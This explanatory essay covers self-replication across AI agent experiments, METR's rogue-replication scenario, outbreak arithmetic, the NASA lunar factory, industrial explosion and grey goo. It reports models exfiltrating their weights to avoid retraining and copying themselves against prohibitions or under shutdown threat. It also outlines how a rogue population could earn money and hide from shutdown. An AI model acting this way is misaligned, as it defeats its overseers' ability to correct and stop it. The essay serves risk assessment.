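These tests are much easier than Palisade's because the agent copies the small program around the model, not the model's weights. The chain ends after one copy, and the agent never has to buy computing power, which Raizada and colleagues thought too complicated to simulate. Their overall score also gives so much weight to speed and economy that it is a poor measure of danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first.

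### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

In all of those experiments, researchers told the agent to copy something. Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave 21 models a job without mentioning copying, though making copies was one way to do it. The agent ran an online service on a cluster of computers. In the first setting, too many requests came in and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available.

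Each model had ten trials in each setting. When the service was overloaded, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time and made 20 copies in total, the number needed. Qwen2.5-72B also solved it every time, but made 66 copies. Under the threat of closure, Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 copies and exceeded what the task required in nine of the ten trials. A later report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most copies under that threat, 90, but kept the service going by the correct method in only two trials. The correct method was to set up a separate service that the automatic closure process did not touch. Some models never found it and kept adding copies to the service that the process was closing down.

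In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, many agents made far more copies of themselves than they needed. This is a real hazard for whoever pays for the computers, but it is not evidence that the agents were trying to survive. They had orders to keep a service running, and a human administrator would also have added copies, because that is the ordinary remedy. The paper's conclusion that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication is therefore too strong. Many of the copies were also incomplete. The Claude, GPT and Gemini agents reached their models over the internet, so their copies contained no weights, and the company running each model could have disabled all of its copies at once.

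A variation comes closer to testing propensity, because it forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in nine of ten trials without this prohibition and in two of ten with it. When the researchers added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three of ten. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the threat of shutdown can override a prohibition, but one extra trial in ten could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models obeyed perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, with or without the threat, which is better evidence of disobedience than the o4-mini result they emphasise.

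Shanghai AI Lab has also published a less alarming assessment. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed most models in the green zone for self-replication, where routine use with monitoring is acceptable, and a few reasoning models in the higher-risk yellow zone.

Other researchers have seen models try to copy their weights when circumstances gave them a reason. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would soon retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a comparison group. The British institute has no evidence so far of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary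 of the institute's findings. Models' capability to copy themselves has grown quickly, and a person can simply ask them to use it. Their propensity to do so unasked seems to depend on what they have been told about their situation.

### How METR imagines a rogue population

A copy on a stolen machine lasts only until the owner notices. METR, the organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had worked out in 2024 what a lasting population of such agents would require. It calls the scenario rogue replication, and Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the text. The steps are roughly these:

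1. An agent starts to run outside anyone's control, for example because somebody has stolen or published its weights.
2. It gets an income, for instance from fraud or paid work online.
3. It spends the money on computing power and starts more copies, which earn money in turn.
4. The copies survive attempts to shut them down by spreading over many places and hiding who is renting or using the machines.
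5. The population grows until money, hardware or its opponents limit it. The larger it is, the more harm it can do.

An agent with money can rent computers instead of breaking into them. This makes the threat harder to spot, because the cloud company sees a paying customer rather than an intruder. But the agent has to pay for the computers, which Palisade's agents did not have to do.

The agents' income would limit how many copies they could run. Palisade's researchers estimate that renting a machine for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $8,760 to $17,520 a year for one copy running continuously. If the agents together earned $10 million a year and spent it all on machines, they could run about 570 to 1,140 copies. Running a million copies would require at least $8.8 billion a year, more than most criminal enterprises could hope to earn, although cheaper hardware would reduce that figure.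 Each copy would also have to cover its own rent, or the population would shrink.

The experiments provide good evidence on installing a copy, but RepliBench only simulated the financial steps and SOCK left them out. None of the tests described here required agents to support themselves for months while a bank, a cloud company and the police tried to stop them.

METR thought authorities probably could not shut down a hidden, scattered population of AI agents. It still gave low priority to a separate danger threshold for rogue replication and preferred to measure how well agents adapt and work independently, according to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary from PulseAugur. These positions are compatible because an agent that can run a business, fool its bank and respond to setbacks for months would be dangerous whether or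 not it copied itself, and testing for those skills would give an earlier warning.

### When the copies outnumber their losses

Epidemiologists use the number R for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The same idea applies to a program that spreads by breaking into computers. If each copy tries a certain number of suitable targets before somebody removes it, then:

R = targets tried × success rate

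The population grows if R is above one and dies out if it is below one. With five targets and Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent, R is 5 × 0.33 = 1.65, and a single copy would lead to an average of about 150 new copies in the tenth generation. With five targets and a success rate of 6 per cent, like that of Claude Opus 4, R is 0.3, and a single copy would have an average of about 0.43 descendants across all later generations.

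A fairly small improvement in a model can therefore turn a nuisance that dies out into one that spreads. Allowing for sampling error in Palisade's results does not move R across 1 in either example. The 33 per cent rate comes from 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 22 and 47 per cent, which puts R between 1.1 and 2.4. The 6 per cent rate comes from 36 runs, which puts R between about 0.1 and 0.9.

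Even when R is 1.65, a line that begins with one copy dies out by chance about 23 per cent of the time, usually because the first copy fails at all five of its targets or its few successors do. If an attacker launched ten copies, at least one line would almost certainly survive.

A strong model can start an outbreak, but how long it lasts depends on the model being copied. If Claude Opus 4.6 attacks five machines at its 81 per cent success rate, it leaves about four copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds only 19 per cent of the time. If each of those copies also attacks five machines, it produces an average of 0.95 new copies (R = 0.95), and the line slowly dies out. To keep spreading at its own rate, Opus 4.6 would have to obtain its own weights, which Anthropic guards.

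Real conditions would change both terms of the formula. Ordinary security measures would reduce the success rate, and Palisade's targets had none. Its web applications also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do. If defences cut the success rate from 33 to 3 per cent, five attempts would give an R of 0.15.

But a copy could make more than five attempts if it had time. Air and colleagues found that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a security company's estimate that businesses typically need ten days to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy that lasted ten days could try 240 targets. Even with a success rate of 3 per cent, R would be 7.2. Detecting the copy in one day instead of ten would reduce R to 0.72, so quick detection could stop an outbreak that better protection against break-ins alone would not. Frequent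 attempts would also help defenders, because each one is another chance to notice the copy.

There must also be 240 suitable targets. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two of the expensive graphics processors that data centres use for AI, while Qwen3.6-27B needs one. Few computers on the internet have such hardware, and a copy would have to find ones that are also reachable and badly protected. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test it because they gave their agents each target's address.

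Scarce hardware also stops growth later on. Suppose there are 1,000 suitable machines and copies choose among them at random. Once copies occupy 400, two in five attempts reach a machine that is already taken, so R falls from 1.65 to 0.99 and the outbreak stops growing. Smaller models and cheaper chips would make more machines suitable, which would let the outbreak grow larger. Air and colleagues expect models of this quality to run on the graphics cards of ordinary home computers soon.

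### The worm of 1988

Self-copying software that nobody can call back is almost as old as the internet. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that broke into computers through weak passwords and a few known flaws, then copied itself from each machine to others. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

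Morris does not seem to have intended any damage. His program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but he feared that administrators would fake the sign it looked for, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and computers slowed to a halt under dozens of copies. The agents in Shanghai that made three times as many copies as they needed had a similar fault, which also required no malice.

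The Morris worm of 1988 had a high reproduction number (R) because it was tiny and most of its targets ran the same flawed software. An AI model is more than a million times larger and can run on only a small share of computers, so on these two factors its R would be lower than the worm's.

The Morris worm was also easier to stop. Within a few days, programmers had taken it apart and published repairs, and it almost never succeeded on a repaired machine. It could only do what Morris had written into it. Palisade's agents found a different way into each target on their own, so repairing one flaw might only lead them to look for another. But they still needed a flaw to exist, so an administrator who had repaired all the easy ones would have stopped most of the models in the table.

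### Why an exact copy cannot evolve

Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a copied file has no errors. Every copy of a model's weights is therefore the same, so natural selection has no variation to act on. Biological viruses escape vaccines because their copies contain errors, a few of which happen to help. People who compare AI agents to viruses often assume, despite this difference, that the agents would also evolve.

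A model could in principle reproduce with variation by training a new model on text it has written. Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tried this with one of the smallest available language models, Qwen3-0.6B. He had it generate two billion tokens (pieces of words) of text, then trained a network of the same design from scratch on that text. This took about two days on a data-centre processor. On standard tests, the new model's advantage over guessing was about a third of the original's.

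More training would help, but it is unclear how much, because Hintze's results fit both a curve that levels off at about 41 per cent and a line that keeps rising. Raising 100 children on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on one high-end home graphics card. The parent is about 200 times smaller than the larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiment. Hintze concludes that this way of reproducing is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model.

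Very small language models did evolve in his experiments. They had at most about a million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and each wrote the instructions for training its successor. One line learned to play a simple catching game perfectly in 107 generations, which took an hour and a quarter on one processor. In a different experiment, models copied their own weights with small random changes. Most populations with the highest rate of change died out, but in 12 of them the models lost the ability to make changes and copied themselves exactly. Most random changes do harm, so a program that stops making them leaves more working descendants, and evolution may therefore stop on its own in this kind of program.

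A population of identical agents cannot improve by natural selection, and anything that defeats one of them should work against the rest, but the agents can still behave differently. In Palisade's runs, agents with the same weights chose different ways to transfer the files and set up the copy, depending on what they found. A person could also retrain the copies or replace them with a better model, as criminals already replace ordinary malware with better versions. Hintze mentions, but did not test, the possibility that a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy a little further. He also warns that a tiny program bred to exploit a security flaw is already feasible, because breeding one takes so few resources.

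### How easily defenders could find the copies

Palisade warns at the end of its paper that "autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical." It expects that even groups with little money may soon be able to release agents that spread by themselves, and stresses that a population scattered over many owners' machines cannot be shut down from a single point. Hintze is less alarmed about large models because he thinks they need so much storage and computing power that one spreading in secret would be easy to detect, although he accepts that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

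Air and colleagues agree that defenders can see a transfer of more than 100 gigabytes, processors that are suddenly busy and a new program answering requests, but they reply that companies working with AI see such things every day. The scarcity of suitable hardware makes detection harder, because a copy can run only on the machines where a large model attracts the least attention. But these machines are expensive. Anyone paying several dollars an hour for a processor has a good reason to check what it is doing, and most of the machines belong to a fairly small number of companies, which could search them for unknown models. Hintze seems right for now about large models on other people's machines. His argument is weaker for a model that rents its own computers, as in METR's scenario, or one that fits on a home computer.

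Defenders would have to act early. A cloud company that finds five copies in the first hour only has to switch off five machines. RAND has studied what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. It considered setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI or occupy the computers it needs. It found none of these reliable, and the first two would badly hurt the people they were supposed to protect.

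### Why companies dropped replication from their thresholds

AI companies used to treat self-replication as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic's original safety policy listed it among the abilities that would require the company's next level of safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" in 2024, which did not by itself require those safeguards, and removed it from the thresholds for that level in 2026. They also report that OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities that can delay a release to a list of research topics.

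The companies' published policies explain part of this. OpenAI puts an ability on the research list if it does not yet meet the criteria for tracking, which include a plausible route to severe harm that testers can measure. Anthropic's checkpoint called for further tests and preparations, while the company's binding thresholds for autonomy focused on whether a model could do AI research by itself. Both choices resemble METR's decision to measure general autonomy first.

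There is a good case for this order of priorities. As long as a company keeps a model's weights secure, the model cannot copy itself, however skilled it is. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use another model's weights. Copying is also only one of METR's steps, and an agent that can copy itself but cannot earn money or hide will not last long. Many harmless models pass the copying test, so a pass is a poor reason to stop a release.

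The case against removing the threshold is that companies did so while the ability was improving quickly. Such a threshold should catch a rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and without one, each company can decide after seeing the result whether it matters. The argument about secure weights also does not apply to models that anyone can download. Developers should test these models before publishing them, because nobody can withdraw the weights later. Alibaba has already published Qwen3.6-27B, the model that made the chain of three copies.

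## The self-reproducing factory NASA designed in 1980

In 1980 a NASA study group designed a machine for the Moon that would copy its own hardware. The design built on John von Neumann's logic from the 1940s. Unlike Palisade's agents, such a machine cannot rely on computers that people have already built.

### A description used twice

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of the NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), recounts a seemingly logical argument that machines could never reproduce. The argument is that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

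Von Neumann's machine avoids this with four components:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, given the right parts;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first gives the tape to the constructor, which follows it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Then it gives the same tape to the copier, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches that machine on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page in any language. Living cells likewise use their DNA as instructions for making proteins and copy it before they divide.

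Von Neumann described a physical self-reproducing machine only informally, as a robot in a sea of spare parts that picks up parts one at a time and throws back the wrong ones. His proof is about a pattern on an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. It shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but a pattern on a grid does not have to find or smelt ore.

The difficulty of self-reproduction also depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. This is very easy because someone else has already built nearly all of the second robot.

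### The 100-tonne seed

The study group met at the University of Santa Clara in California for about ten weeks in the summer of 1980. It wanted a factory that would live on lunar soil and sunlight, starting from a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. These are the group's estimates for the seed's components:

| Component | Task | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
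| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil | 4.4 |
| Five paving robots | Melt soil into foundation slabs | 12 |
| Chemical plant | Extract metals and other materials | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication machines | Cast and cut parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Store, move and join parts | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile robots | Install and repair machinery | 4 |
| Central computer | Control everything | 2.2 |
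| Solar canopy | Generate electricity | 22 |
| Radio beacons | Guide the robots | 1 |
| **Total** | | **63–146** |

The total leaves out 3 tonnes of equipment for making electronics, which the group listed in brackets.

After landing, the paving robots would focus sunlight on the soil to melt it into slabs of basalt, and other robots would set up the machinery on top. A year later the factory would be a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. It would then produce 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, enough for a second factory. The group chose the one-year replication time as a trial value rather than deriving it, then estimated how much machinery and power that would take. It called its numbers crude.

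If every factory makes one copy a year after the first year of setting up, the number of factories after T working years is:

N = 2^(T − 1)

After 11 working years there would be 1,024 factories, producing 102,400 tonnes a year. The study counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory sits idle during the two-week lunar night, so reaching that output would take 22 calendar years. Simple doubling gives only 1,600 tonnes a year after ten calendar years.

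Freitas and Gilbreath nevertheless write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years". They mean ten working years, and they assume that all the factories build each new one together, which multiplies their number by about 2.7 a year instead of 2. Covering the whole Moon would take about three billion seeds, and simple doubling would produce that many in some 65 calendar years if no resources ran out first.

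### The last few per cent

The study's most useful idea is its analysis of closure, which identifies what a self-reproducing factory will run short of. To achieve closure, the factory must be able to handle all the matter it is made of, generate enough energy in the right form, and control every step of its own construction. Matter includes both raw materials and finished parts, so a factory that extracts plenty of iron may still fall short because it can't make a ball bearing.

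Parts are awkward because every machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, k new kinds. The total is then:

total = N / (1 − k)

If the designers start with 10,000 kinds of part, they end up with 20,000 when k is 0.5 and 100,000 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world's industry as a whole makes all of its own machines, so k must eventually fall below 1, but Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

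For raw materials the group could do better than guess, because the Apollo missions had brought back soil. The amount of soil needed per tonne of factory, for any one element, is:

soil = share of the element in the factory / (extraction efficiency × share of the element in the soil)

The group assumed that 93 per cent of each element could be extracted from the soil. Soil from the lunar plains is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a factory that was one-tenth aluminium would need only 1.6 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory to supply the metal. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was only 0.1 per cent copper would need 75 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory to supply the copper. Aluminium wire, which the design uses, is therefore a better choice than copper wire.

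How much soil the factory must dig depends on the rarest element it needs. For a design limited to 18 elements, the group calculated 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory. For one using the 84 elements that American industry used, the figure was 2,984 tonnes, and an appendix estimated that such a factory would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. In either case, obtaining the first 90 per cent of the materials took only 2 to 14 tonnes of soil. The group concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports vitamin parts, and the most likely ones were microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

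Importing 5 per cent of each factory's mass would let shipments from Earth limit the population's growth. Each new 100-tonne factory would need 5 tonnes from Earth, so going from one factory to 1,024 would take 5,115 tonnes, or more than 200 flights of 25 tonnes. Half of that would be for the last doubling. If Earth could send only 50 tonnes a year, the Moon would gain ten factories a year, however many it already had. Growth would be linear instead of exponential, and the supplier would control the rate. If the supplier stopped shipping, growth would stop at once, and the existing factories would fail as their imported parts wore out.

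Later designers accepted this dependence. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate it by remote control at first, and it would make more and more of its own parts as it grew. Such plans are still quite uncertain, and this one's estimates of the final result range from 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000.

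### What people have built

NASA never built the lunar factory. The study group had proposed developing it in four stages. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy must then do the same, which the group called the fertility test. In the second, the robot also makes other products. In the third, it has only metal bars, ingots and sheets to work with, and in the fourth, only soil and ore. Researchers have since built several machines that copy themselves, nearly all of them at the first stage.

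Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University described the best-known self-replicating robot in *Nature* in 2005. It was a tower of four cubes, each about 10 centimetres wide and cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel. The tower bent over, picked up more cubes with electromagnets and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied finished cubes, each with its own motor and computer, placed them at preset positions and provided electricity through the table, so the tower did little more to build its copy than the robot that inserts a fuse.

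RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, prints parts for copies of itself but can't assemble them. The first version could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People supplied the plastic, motors, electronics and metal rods, and then put the copy together. RepRaps spread around the world only because hobbyists wanted them enough to do this work.

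In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported a living example of self-replication, in small clusters of frog cells. As the clusters swam in a dish, they pushed loose cells into piles, and large enough piles grew into new swimming clusters within about five days. Using a computer search, the team found that clusters shaped like Pac-Man kept replicating for more generations. The researchers had to supply fresh loose cells each time, all of them made by frogs, and a living cell is a far more complicated part than a motor.

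Matthew Moses and Gregory Chirikjian, who have both built self-replicating robots, reviewed the field in 2020. In 2003, Chirikjian's group had shown that a small wheeled robot could follow lines on the floor, collect prefabricated sections and join them into a copy of itself. In 2025, Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, presented robots made of motorised bars with magnetic ends. These robots can grow by attaching more bars or taking them from other robots, but they cannot make the bars. The NASA group hoped to import a twentieth of its factory, but for the machines built so far, people must supply almost every part that is hard to make.

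### An economy in which robots build robots

Recent writers avoid the problem of fitting an industry into 100 tonnes by starting with the whole economy. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) suppose that AI systems can do all mental work and robots can do all physical work. Robot factories could then build more robot factories. They stress that a single robot probably could not copy itself and that only the whole collection of mines, plants and machines could.

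Two estimates of the doubling time both assume today's physical technology. The first compares factories' output with the value of their capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently a slip). If all that output went into new factories, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by half or more.

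The second calculation starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, working day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It pays for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of new factories and for savings on human mental labour, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year, though they write "a few years" in one line of their appendix. The world's stock of industrial robots last doubled in six years.

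Neither calculation tests closure. The factories in the first buy chips and ore from elsewhere, and a robot in the second that has earned $100,000 can be duplicated only if someone sells the parts.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) deals with this better. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, so his calculation includes both the steel for the robots and the ore for the steel. He applies von Neumann's method for calculating how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. He finds that the economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

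In a longer technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a typical growth rate is 0.788 per year, which gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 0.788, or about ten and a half months. Binder's later *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets factories change their production methods to suit robots and gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought go further and think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and his Forethought colleague MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doubling. The main evidence is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, much as Zykov's tower picked up finished cubes, so they are a poor guide to how fast an industry can make robots from rock.

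### Chips, energy and missing electricians

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Growth from today's economy would be slower. In his model, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years.

Energy also slows growth afterwards. A fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. He is less worried about metals, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much.

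Chips are the weaker point in his case. A reader of Part 1 objected that factories for the most advanced chips are so complicated and slow to build that money might not be enough to double them every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he admitted that he had not investigated in detail and that a larger sector in his tables could hide a bottleneck. That admission is serious because an economy can depend on a product that accounts for a tiny share of spending. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. NASA's factory would similarly have depended on vitamin parts, which were light but which it could not make itself.

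Binder's general answer to bottlenecks is that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. That is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to learn those tasks too in that time. His argument works for jobs that a retrained shop assistant could do, but less well for building lithography machines.

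The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether full automation will happen, which the tables cannot settle. Binder's analysis has the same limitation, according to a note accompanying Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with him. It shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

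Explosive growth has not begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of it and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*, reports that the companies building data centres cannot find enough electricians and other tradespeople. Binder could fairly reply that robots would end this shortage, but for now AI's own expansion depends on human tradespeople.

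### If the factory made weapons

A military version could copy itself the same way, putting part of its output into weapons and the rest into more factories. Each drone it made would delay its growth slightly. Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. If output doubles yearly, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival. A small country could outgun a populous one, and a government would depend less on its citizens as soldiers and taxpayers.

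Closure would also matter for an AI takeover. Michael Vermeer's study of extinction found that an AI bent on killing everyone would have to survive without people to maintain it. A robot economy with full closure would meet that condition, but a robot army without such an economy would last only until its spare parts ran out. Davidson and Hadshar think many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make a takeover happen sooner.

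Neither they nor Binder claims that anyone is developing a weapon that copies itself. They worry about an arms industry without workers, not battle robots like those in *Horizon Zero Dawn*. With any technology close to today's, a robot that reproduced on the battlefield would have to bring a mine, a refinery and a chip plant with it. Even NASA's simplified seed is a disc wider than a football pitch is long, roofed with solar cells. It cannot move, so an enemy could find it from orbit and bomb it.

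Armies can also expand weapons production rapidly without self-reproducing factories. If Ukraine meets its target of 7 million drones in 2026, its output will have risen almost ninefold in three years, or about doubled each year. It has relied on human workers and many imported components.

*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the NASA study, provides that people can override the factory's controls from outside at any time, including to shut it down. A military buyer might leave out this override, as the robots' makers did in *Horizon Zero Dawn*. But as long as the factory imported its chips, suppliers could still stop it from growing by withholding them, without needing access to its controls.

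## Grey goo, or self-copying machines that consume living matter

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described a machine smaller than a living cell that could copy itself in about a quarter of an hour, compared with a year for NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed. He warned that if such machines could feed on plants and animals, they might reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. People call this scenario grey goo, though Drexler wrote that the machines need be neither grey nor gooey. He meant that something could replace all life and still be less interesting than a weed. The physicist Freeman Dyson had raised a similar concern in a 1972 lecture, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The novel *Prey* and the game *Horizon Zero Dawn* both use versions of the scenario.

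### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

Drexler's machine has a tiny robot arm that adds atoms to an unfinished copy, a tape that holds the instructions, a device that reads the tape, and a simple computer. In the passage reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, he estimates that these parts would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumes a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, roughly the speed of a fast enzyme, the machine would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds.

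Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings:

N = 2^36 = 68,719,476,736

If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36. Drexler adds that the doubling population would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. His arithmetic is right. If the billion atoms are mostly carbon, one machine weighs about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms, and the population reaches a tonne after 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after 38.

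All of this assumes that every machine always has enough material and energy. Drexler's machine floats in a bottle of prepared chemicals, and he points out that the bottle would run dry long before the population outweighed the Earth. A kilogram of chemicals would last about 15 hours, and a bottle ten times as large would last only 55 minutes longer. A shorter doubling time would only make the machines run out of chemicals sooner. To threaten life on Earth, they would have to find material outside the bottle, break down wood, leaves and flesh, and turn the pieces into the molecules they need. A machine that could do this would be much harder to build than one that works with prepared chemicals.

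### What the machines could live on

Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study, made the first detailed calculation of how fast this could happen in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means eating an ecosystem. Machines built mainly of carbon would gain little from consuming rock, which contains only about 320 parts per million of carbon and almost no usable energy. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and it burns, so it could supply both raw material and fuel.

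Freitas thinks the smallest plausible machine of this kind would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed the copying, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

Distance is good protection against a laboratory accident but not against a planned attack, because an attacker could release the machines at many sites at once. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the planet from a single starting point, but only six hours if they were released at 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

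Scarce elements would also slow down machines that consume living matter, as they would NASA's factory. The designs Freitas examined contain 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2 per cent. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, unless the designers found a substitute.

### Speed and waste heat

Freitas considers heat the most important limit. He uses Drexler's estimate that building carbon-rich products would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram if the designers did not prioritize efficiency. The faster the machines multiply, the more heat they release per second, and the Earth can lose that heat only by warming up and radiating more into space.

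The last doubling matters most, because it makes as many machines as all the earlier ones together. Freitas puts the world's living matter at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, which at 100 megajoules per kilogram gives 5 × 10^23 joules of heat. In his simplified model, an Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the sun. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is then:

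time = 5 × 10^23 / 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds

This is about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. He chose 4°C because climate scientists would notice a change of that size almost immediately. The table shows how the time changes if the machines are more efficient or the planet gets hotter. (The model starts at 8°C because it leaves out the greenhouse effect.)

| Average temperature of the Earth | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
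|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Beyond the last row, heat from the machines would start to destroy the living matter they consume. Water boils at 100°C, and wood can catch fire at about 230°C.

Heat barely slows the early growth. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until the Earth reaches 27°C. If distance is ignored, a single machine would produce 50 million tonnes of copies in under two hours. That is only 0.001 per cent of the world's living matter, but from then on heat would make each doubling take about twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings together would take about seven months.

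The figure of 20 months is too long even on Freitas's own numbers. He calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the heat he assumes for the last doubling. Machines that released that much heat would run out of fuel before converting the whole biosphere. If they burned all the available fuel while keeping the warming to 4°C, they would finish in about four months.

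### How far the warning depends on someone watching

Freitas concludes that fast machines would produce enough heat for satellites to detect them early, while slow ones would leave time to respond. Extremely slow ones might not outpace plant regrowth, which he estimates could replace losses of somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter a year.

The programmer Hal Finney objected to this in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), a message to an internet mailing list. The 20 months apply only if the machines grow slowly to avoid detection. Finney thought this absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York before they noticed a warmer planet. Detection would therefore be easier than Freitas assumed, but an attacker would also gain nothing by keeping the machines slow once people had seen them, so the lower rows of the table become more relevant.

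Finney also doubted the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Plants need only about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and anyone designing machines to escape notice would try to make them efficient. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the warning time would fall from seven months to three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, although Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. The warning time therefore depends mostly on the machines' energy requirement, which nobody can measure until somebody builds one.

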